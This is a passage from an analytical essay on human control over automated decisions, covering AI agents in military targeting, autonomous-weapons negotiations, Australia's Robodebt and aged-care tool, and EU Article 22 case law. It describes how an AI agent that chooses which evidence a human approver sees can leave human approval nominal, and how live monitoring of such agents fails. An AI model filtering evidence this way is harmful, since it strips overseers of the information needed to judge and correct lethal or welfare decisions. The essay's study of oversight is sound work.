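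Davidovic compares this with a case where the police tell a prosecutor about a suspect's gun but not about the video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but what the police left out explains the mistake. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification for a strike. She thinks an army can't meet that standard if an agent has chosen the evidence.

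Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and deciding which particular person or object to attack. Lind did only the legal classification, and with incomplete information. Sari argues that nobody can fully verify an autonomous weapon's target when switching the weapon on, because the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will attack. This is a problem for Wood's idea that commanders can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand, at least if the limits are loose.

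Commanders have always relied on others to sort the evidence, though, and a tired analyst could also have discarded the aid worker's report, leaving Lind no better informed. But a person would then have made that judgement and could answer for it, which matters a great deal to anyone who shares Heyns's view of dignity. For the families in the trucks, it matters more whether analysts or agents miss fewer reports like this one, and Davidovic gives no figures on that.

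She considers other ways to keep people in control. Engineers exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but she thinks this judgement is too remote to explain a particular strike, because the agent changes its plans as it goes. People could also monitor the agent live, but it works so fast that they would need another AI tool to keep up. They would then be judging whether the software was working properly rather than whether these trucks were a lawful target.

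Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She wants armies to stop treating a person's approval as the main safeguard and to rely more on testing, on limits that no language model interprets, and on rules about how far human judgement may be from the outcome. For example, a fixed rule could forward every message from an aid organisation to Lind.

It is unclear how much of this armies already do. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, is built around a language model. But she quotes the AI strategy of January 2026, in which the US defence department promises agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

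### Review in practice

In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) warned diplomats in Geneva in June about "nominal human control", in which people seem to carry out important legal, safety and ethical checks but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Lind mainly lacked information, and other officers may also lack time.

The best-known reports of such review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. They said the army allowed officers to rely on it after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time, and that officers often spent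 only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

If that sample was typical, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that the target was a man would have caught very few of these mistakes. The check might reveal that a militant's old phone now belonged to a woman, but not that it belonged to another man.

The Israeli army denied the report, telling The Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

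Outsiders can't verify either account. The officers were anonymous, but there were six of them. The army could have described its rules accurately even if the officers were right about the 20 seconds, since people break rules or follow them only superficially. But the army and the officers disagree about what the system does. Records of how long each review took, and how many targets the reviewers rejected, would help settle the matter, as Cigna's internal records did for its doctors.

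Language models have since been used in war too, including, according to Davidovic, the 2026 war on Iran. Davidovic also cites news reports that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault for a strike on a school there. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon about the role of AI. Until there is an answer, the strike isn't good evidence about AI either way.

Bode wants officers to be able to cross-check a system's output against other sources and challenge it. She also wants them to stay in touch with the people who worked on the system earlier, and to keep records for passing concerns along the chain of command. These measures would have helped Lind if they had let her open the reports the agent had discarded.

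In *Losing the Loop*, an article for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that software can narrow an officer's options before she reviews them. They propose compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, with more people involved when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. These two rules conflict in war, where the riskiest decisions often allow the least time.

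### The military case for autonomy

Autonomous weapons can be fast enough to stop attacks that people can't. Suppose 30 small drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second, and its radar detects them six kilometres away, which gives the defenders two minutes. If an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only eight, and at least 22 drones will get through. She could approve an attack on the whole swarm at once, but then she wouldn't be judging each target.

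Speed helps attackers too, since a rocket launcher can fire and drive off within minutes. Davidovic accepts that speed wins wars and that processing data is one of the main things that slow armies down.

Communications also fail. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone that can steer itself may still reach its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If the pilot chose the target before losing contact, a person still made the main decision. But a drone that loses contact before anyone has found a target can only go home or choose one itself. An army that always requires a person's approval will have to give up that attack, and its enemy may not follow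 the same rule.

Autonomy can also save soldiers' lives. If a machine enters a building first and someone blows it up, no soldier dies. A country with a small army and a large, hostile neighbour has an especially strong reason to want machines that don't each need an operator.

Machines might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a speeding car because it might contain a bomb that would kill him. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can hold its fire because it doesn't have to protect itself. Annett and Giordano agree that autonomy can reduce some kinds of human error and overload. If such weapons did spare civilians, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths, and those who want a person to decide on each killing would have to justify those deaths.

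But the evidence that they do is much thinner than the evidence about bail. A court usually learns whether a released defendant came back. An army that bombs a house may never learn who was inside, and it may not want to publish what it does learn. The enemy also tries to fool the software, so a weapon that did well in last year's tests could do badly this year. If both sides automate, each gains less from speed and has less time to stop a mistake from escalating.

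### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard it can be for a company to limit what a military does with its AI. The US military already used Anthropic's Claude for work such as analysing intelligence and planning operations. The defence department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

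Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 26 February that weapons operating without human involvement might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems weren't reliable enough to run them. The defence department said it had no interest in such weapons but wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

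The department had a point about authority, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. However, a supplier may know better than any general where its model fails, and meaningful human control requires someone with that knowledge to act on it.

The exception for weapons was also narrower than it sounds, because it didn't stop the military from having Claude sort intelligence for strikes that an officer would then approve. Davidovic thinks human judgement disappears in this work.

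### What the states agreed

The CCW's experts had begun 2026 with a fairly demanding draft. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to ensure it. States should limit what types of target an autonomous weapon can attack, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it makes. They should prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it deactivates itself. The draft also said that states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

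The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after removing or weakening several of these points. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks, the chair says he removed the paragraph on making and stockpiling weapons because some states thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and rejected it, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had.

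The main phrase became "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer describes the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

States discussed the report a week later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects still missing from the report, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Those limits would matter a great deal for a weapon run by an AI agent, which could otherwise change the plan its commander had approved.

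The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a new treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the existing treaty's 128 member states gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it should be legally binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

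Many states had wanted more. JURIST describes the 98 states in a count by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, as supporting negotiations or being open to them, although the count's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that they all backed a treaty. These states couldn't outvote the United States and Russia, because the convention works by consensus.

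### What each side means by control

The United States favoured voluntary norms. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the country has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". Its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so some weapons may need more human involvement than others. In September its delegate praised the experts for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the laws of war. On this view, judgement is valuable because it helps an army obey the law.

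Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that critics often call "meaningful human control" vague and impractical. The complaint is fair, but "appropriate levels" of human judgment is no clearer.

Russia also calls human control important for obeying the law, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. If every state can define control for itself, a promise to keep it rules out very little. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons have big humanitarian advantages. Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, said that the agreed wording doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Defenders of meaningful human control could accept this point, since they allow people to exercise control in advance.

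The European states disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and wanted treaty negotiations to start. Switzerland also wanted a binding treaty, but was open to combining it with political commitments. France wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It was willing to negotiate an instrument but also to accept a weaker mandate. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support and didn't call for a treaty.

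The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and it regretted the outcome in November. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting all others to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as when soldiers fire from it. Recognising those circumstances takes much more knowledge of the situation than recognising a tank, so the rule would keep autonomous weapons from making some of the hardest judgements.

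It would also bar autonomous weapons from attacking ordinary trucks like the ones on Lind's road, even if they really were carrying ammunition, because civilian trucks become military targets only through their use. But Lind approved the strike after an agent chose the trucks, so her missile wasn't an autonomous weapon and neither of the Red Cross's limits would have applied.

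## Whether people can overturn wrong automated welfare decisions

Unlike the families on Major Lind's road, who couldn't appeal against her missile, people who lose a benefit can usually appeal, often to an independent tribunal, and may have months to do so. If the power to contest a decision protects anyone from bad software, it should protect them. But it didn't protect hundreds of thousands of people in Australia between 2015 and 2019, and Australians are now arguing over whether something similar is happening to older people who need care at home.

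### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It began in 2015 as a way to save money. It didn't use AI, and its most important calculation was simple division.

In Australia, unemployment benefits fall if a recipient earns more than a certain amount in a fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the benefits agency, Centrelink, which adjusted their payments. The tax office's records showed how much each employer had paid someone over the year. If that total was much higher than the earnings a recipient had reported, Centrelink might have overpaid them. Officials used to look into such mismatches themselves, and could ask the employer for payslips.

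Under Robodebt, a computer compared the two records and sent a letter to people whose figures didn't match, telling them to go online and confirm or correct the annual figure. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce their old payslips, the computer spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. It then calculated the benefits they should have received on that income and treated anything they had been paid above that amount as a debt, which the government could use debt collectors to recover.

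By law, the government had to show that someone owed it money, but Robodebt made welfare recipients show that they didn't. The scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, so a recipient might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts this reversal of the burden of proof among the scheme's legal failings. Another was the use of average income instead of actual income, which left the debts without real evidence.

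### An invented A$13,000

Suppose Mia works for half the year and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

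The annual total is right, but averaging has moved half of her wages into the months when she had no job. This makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 of income in every benefit fortnight, or A$13,000 in all.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules, which were complicated. In a simplified version, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, Mia would be entitled to only A$50. The computer calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

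Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people usually claim unemployment benefits because their income has just changed, so the government was using the method on the people it suited least. Carney notes that the government already held data contradicting the assumption that recipients had steady incomes.

People who want the more accurate decider to decide have no reason to defend Robodebt. The legal rule was about fortnightly income, but the software applied a different rule that was easier to automate. It therefore wasn't the simple rule-applying software that Canada's guide leaves out, though it might look like it.

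### Winning one case at a time

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. The tribunal could consider a debt afresh and replace the government's decision with its own. In 2017 Carney, then a member of the tribunal, ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt, but the scheme carried on for more than two years after his ruling.

A ruling like his settled only that case. The tribunal's lower level didn't publish its decisions on benefits, so someone in Perth had no easy way to learn that someone in Melbourne had already won with the same argument. The government could have appealed to the upper level, which did publish its decisions, but it accepted its losses in individual cases and kept averaging people's incomes.

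If few people appeal, an agency that drops wrong claims only on appeal can lose every case and still pursue most of the money. Suppose it wrongly claims A$2,000 from each of 10,000 people, and 200 of them appeal and all win. The agency gives up A$400,000 and can go on demanding the other A$19.6 million.

The government would have found a court ruling harder to ignore, but it could also stop a case before the court ruled. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which left the judges with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case did reach a result in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Earlier that month, it had announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone.

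*Robodebt Royal Commission*, by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the later public inquiry. She found it "disheartening" that the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner and a government legal office had all failed to hinder the scheme. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law.

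The right to contest that Kaminski and Urban propose would have given Mia notice, a hearing and an impartial reviewer. The tribunal could have given her all three, but her appeal would not have stopped the same computer from sending her neighbour a bill.

### Taking people out

Holmes's inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. An official who phoned Mia's old employer would have learned when she left. An official who only listened to Mia might still have wondered why someone with a steady job would claim benefits.

 

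Even before Robodebt, officials sometimes averaged incomes themselves, so having a person make the decision didn't rule out the method. An official told to average incomes, with no time to phone anyone, would have sent Mia the same bill. But officials couldn't have sent nearly as many. Centrelink used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year, and by late 2016 it was sending roughly that many letters a week.

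According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, an average of about A$2,200 a debt. A further class action settlement in 2025 took the total cost to A$2.4 billion. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal and changed some related rules. Carney tests the new arrangements by imagining another flawed system and asking how anyone would find out about it, how they would get a decision reviewed, and whether one person's success would lead the government to fix the system. He concludes that people again have adequate ways to correct errors in their own cases, but that the reforms neglect harm caused by the system as a whole.

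### A result the assessor can't change

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for help such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their own homes. An assessor meets the applicant and enters answers about her health and circumstances into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The software applies the rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place her in one of eight funding levels, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. A separate algorithm determines how urgently she needs the help. Like Robodebt, the system uses fixed rules rather than machine learning.

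Assessors could once override the algorithm's result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* reports that a Senate hearing heard the government had decided in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget to end this, and that the change took effect when the programme began on 1 November 2025. An official email from October 2025, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), explains that an official known as a delegate still decides each person's level but has to follow the prescribed rules. Because those rules determine the outcome, the decision is in substance automated, even though a person formally makes it.

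At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was. One answer is that they can visit people, which software can't do. If a man insists that he cooks for himself, an assessor can notice that his fridge is empty. But if she records this correctly and the software still gives him too little help, she can't do anything about it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, found in a report on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors have no power to replace a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One was to give people plain explanations, a way to seek review, and access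 to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but couldn't yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. That is a good test of openness because reproducing a result lets people prove a mistake. For example, a daughter could enter her mother's answers and show that they give a different funding level from the one in the letter.

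### How good is the tool?

The department says money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because if assessors can change results, two people with the same needs may get different amounts of help when one has a more generous assessor.

But a consistent tool can still be inaccurate, and there is little evidence about how accurate this one is. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* objects that the tool combines 11 separate tests and that their errors compound. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only 57 percent of people. This figure overstates the problem, because a small mistake on one test may not change a person's funding level, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's more worrying complaint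 is that nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people turn out to need.

The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and to more than 200,000 assessments it used to revise the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials had involved earlier versions of both the tool and the law. This may explain why Aged Care Guide, citing Senate evidence, reports that nobody trialled the algorithm before its launch. Testing the questions is useful, but it doesn't show that the final rules turn the answers into the right amount of care.

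The Ombudsman criticised the lack of a remedy, but didn't check the tool's clinical results or estimate how often they were wrong. We know much more about what went wrong with Robodebt, so people who call the tool a second Robodebt are claiming more than the evidence supports. They are right, though, that officials once again can't correct a result they believe is wrong.

Aged Care Guide's figures on requests for review offer limited evidence of how often people have a case. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the decisions they ruled on, but only 24 percent of all requests led to that result. As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, the 59 percent figure doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong in general. Some people who withdrew may have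 got what they wanted by another route, while others may have been too ill to continue.

Delay matters more in aged care appeals than in most others. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average. An 88-year-old who waits two months for an assessment and then several more for a review may fall and move permanently into a nursing home before the review ends.

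### Would an override help?

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision if the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The Senate has passed an opposition bill to restore the override, but the government moved to shut down debate on it, Aged Care Insite reports. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) says that in November a Senate committee also called for a change in the law.

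The government has preferred narrower fixes, such as letting assessors edit an assessment afterwards. A critic in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* calls this inefficient and a way of avoiding deeper questions about the tool. Editing helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box. But if every answer is true and the funding level is still too low, the assessor can raise it only by entering something false. This is worse than letting assessors openly override the result, because it hides their disagreement from anyone trying to improve the tool.

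The government also expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as exceptional. If the rules work badly for everyone with early dementia, for example, none of those people is an exception. An independent review of the algorithms, which the government plans to publish in the first half of 2027, is better able to find that kind of fault.

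Yesil, a doctor, makes the related point that the power to override doesn't repair the scoring. It helps only people whose assessor notices the mistake and is willing to act. It could also do harm if assessors override correct results. If the tool is wrong about one person in 20, assessors will reduce the number of errors only if they correct its mistakes at more than 19 times the rate at which they overturn its correct results. If it is wrong about one person in three, they need only correct mistakes at more than twice that rate. Nobody has published an error rate that would show which case is closer.

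The department could compare assessors' judgement with the tool's by taking a random sample of a few thousand people, asking assessors to record the level of help they would choose before seeing the tool's result, and sending experienced clinicians to assess the same people independently. Until then, the case for letting assessors override the tool rests mainly on which mistakes are worse. Giving someone too little help can put them in hospital, while giving them too much costs money. With a fixed budget, however, that money comes from the care of people further down the queue, whom the assessor doesn't see.

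Australia's job-seekers have had reason to distrust human judgement too. The government pays private companies to help them find work, and staff at these companies can recommend financial penalties for people who miss appointments or break other conditions. *Employment services are failing and need radical overhaul* (2025), by the welfare group ACOSS, describes an Ombudsman's report which found that more than half of these recommendations were later overturned. The companies also failed to record people's full circumstances, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations.

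The government responded by setting aside A$44 million, largely to pay for more "human decision-makers" who will consider someone's circumstances before cutting or cancelling a payment, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response* (2026). This is sensible if they have better information and less reason to penalise people than the companies' staff did. Otherwise they will only add another formal approval to the process.

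### Officials, courts and queues

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials and judges did as much damage as software. The Dutch tax authority gave parents an allowance that covered part of their childcare costs. For years, if parents couldn't prove that they had paid the rest in full, the authority demanded the whole allowance back. A family that received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 might have to repay all of it. This affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom lost their savings or their homes, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

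Software gave applications a risk score that helped decide which ones officials would examine, and for some years it treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But officials then examined the files and demanded the money. The country's highest administrative court accepted their all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019, so parents could appeal to it and still lose. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester, who blames failures like these on several things besides secret algorithms, including political pressure, complicated rules and a lack of legal aid.

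Much of the harm from New Zealand's benefit suspensions in 2026 came from a backlog of work for staff. When payments stop automatically, even a small shortage of staff can do a lot of damage. Suppose software suspends 500 payments a week until an official has checked some documents, and the officials can check only 400. After ten weeks, 1,000 people are waiting, and the next person to join the queue will go without money for two and a half weeks, even if her documents are in order.

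Requiring a person to approve every payment would make that queue longer. It would be better to require a person's approval only to stop a payment, and to let the software keep paying until someone has reviewed the case. The office would lose money by paying some people who weren't entitled to it, but its backlog would no longer leave anyone unable to buy food.

### What a human decider would have prevented

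These cases went wrong for different reasons, and having a person make the decision would have helped with only some of them.

| What went wrong | Where | Would a human decider have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad rule | Robodebt's averaging, Dutch demands for full repayment | Only if she was free to depart from the rule and chose to |
| No power to override | Australian aged care | Yes, where she noticed a wrong result |
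| A reversed burden of proof | Robodebt | Only if she had to find evidence herself |
| Appeals that changed nothing for others | Robodebt | No |
| Too few staff | New Zealand | No, and it might have made the wait longer |

A human decision-maker would probably have helped most with Robodebt's debts if required to get evidence of a person's fortnightly earnings before sending a bill. That requirement matters more than whether a human makes the decision, because a computer under the same requirement could have requested payroll records from employers and sent no bill if it didn't receive them.

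The Dutch case shows that human review adds little when officials agree with a harsh rule or believe they have to apply it. The parents needed a legislature or a court willing to change the rule. Publishing the rule can help with this, since anyone who saw Mia's calculation written out would have quickly spotted the problem.

Robodebt's ignored appeals need a different remedy. A legislature could require that an agency that loses a case because its method is unlawful has, say, 28 days to either appeal to a court that publishes its rulings or stop using the method on anyone. In 2017, such a law would have forced the Australian government to defend averaging in public or give it up.

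## What the law accepts as a human decision

In Australia's aged-care programme, an official formally decides how much help each person gets but can't change the software's result. Lawmakers and judges elsewhere have been considering whether a decision like that counts as a human one for almost fifty years, and they still disagree about how much the human has to do.

### From France in 1978 to Article 22

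The French data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct, even in part, on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, as long as it wasn't the only basis for the decision.

The European Union adopted something close to the looser rule in a 1995 directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their work, creditworthiness or conduct. While drafting the directive, the European Commission had warned that a computer's result can look so objective that an official gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. But the word "solely" seemed to exclude that official's decisions from the rule, because a person had still made them.

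The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018, kept the word "solely" in Article 22. The article applies if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

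An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to the use of sensitive data, such as health records.

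### One refused loan

Suppose Nora asks a German bank for €8,000 to replace her car. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 41 out of 100, and the bank hardly ever lends to anyone below 50. An employee looks at the score and sends a refusal. When Nora asks why, the bank says her score was too low and that it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency says it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

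A woman known as OQ was in much the same position. A lender had refused her a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't reveal which factors it used or how much each counted. She complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018, lost, and went to court. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

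In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation, and that software had plainly produced the score. The effect on OQ, the loan applicant, was significant because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

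The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, Nora couldn't demand an explanation from the agency. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank wouldn't have the information to provide it. Splitting the work between two companies would have let both of them avoid Article 22.

Calling a score a decision is a stretch, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) identified this as the less clear part of the case. Banks also rely heavily on payslips, and nobody thinks an employer decides on a loan by issuing one. A payslip differs from a score, though, because it doesn't evaluate the person and the applicant can read and check it. The court accepted the German judges' finding that lenders relied strongly on the score, so it didn't have to work out how anyone would prove this.

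For Nora, the ruling means that the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The German judges thought that only one provision of German law could authorise the scoring, and they doubted that it did, because it regulated the use of scores, not their production. The CJEU left that question to them. So more than five years after OQ complained, she had won an important point of law but still didn't know whether SCHUFA had breached Article 22.

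### The explanation Nora can demand

Nora now wants to know why she got 41. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain data about her. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

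An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result.

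Suppose the agency starts everyone at 75 points, then takes off 12 for each missed payment and 10 for living in Nora's postcode. She has two missed payments on her record, so her score is 75 − 24 − 10 = 41. The agency could tell her that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 53 and probably got the loan. If one of those missed payments belongs to another woman with the same name, Nora would know which mistake to correct.

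But she would also have passed, with a score of 51, if she had lived across the river. An agency that mentioned only the missed payments would be telling the truth, but it would hide the effect of her address, which she would want to know. The CJEU's standard should prevent this, because the explanation has to let her understand which of her data the agency used. German law also required agencies to notify people before using their address in a score, and banned scores based on address alone.

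Nora may understand an explanation without being able to check it. Australia's Ombudsman asked whether outside experts could reproduce the aged-care tool's results, which they would need the formula to do. The CJEU addressed part of this problem when it ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally refused access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

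The ruling also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the assessment used to refuse CK differed from the favourable one it had described to her. This bears on Tasioulas's worry about reasons made up afterwards, because a company can't satisfy the court with a plausible account of a calculation it didn't use.

### A rewrite that isn't law yet

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, while the new text would have described when companies may make them. It would also have made clear that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would have made the contract exception much easier to use, because an employee could nearly always assess a loan by hand.

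Member states seem to have disliked the first change more than the second. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs in March that governments were dropping the new structure. The Council of the EU's compromise text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returns to the language of a right. But in its introductory notes, the Council still explains that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

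None of this has been adopted. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but that the European Parliament had not agreed one and had more than 1,000 amendments to consider. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February. Negotiations can start only after that, and until they finish, Nora can rely on Article 22 as it stands.

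The proposals also leave "solely" undefined, so a bank could not learn from either the Commission's wording or the May text how much its employee has to do. Adams-Prassl thinks the right has failed in its present form.

### How much a person has to do

European regulators said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 through token human oversight. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

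An Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it said that its staff had reviewed the cases. It was up to Uber to show that this review was meaningful, and the judges weren't convinced that it was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them.

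Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A bank therefore can't turn an automated refusal into a human decision by using an employee just to forward it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

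But the British test matters less than it might, because the act also made automated decisions much easier to justify. A company can now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as it informs people and lets them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The tight restrictions remain only for decisions that use sensitive data. If Nora lived in Leeds, the bank could let software refuse her, and she would have to ask if she wanted a person to intervene. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

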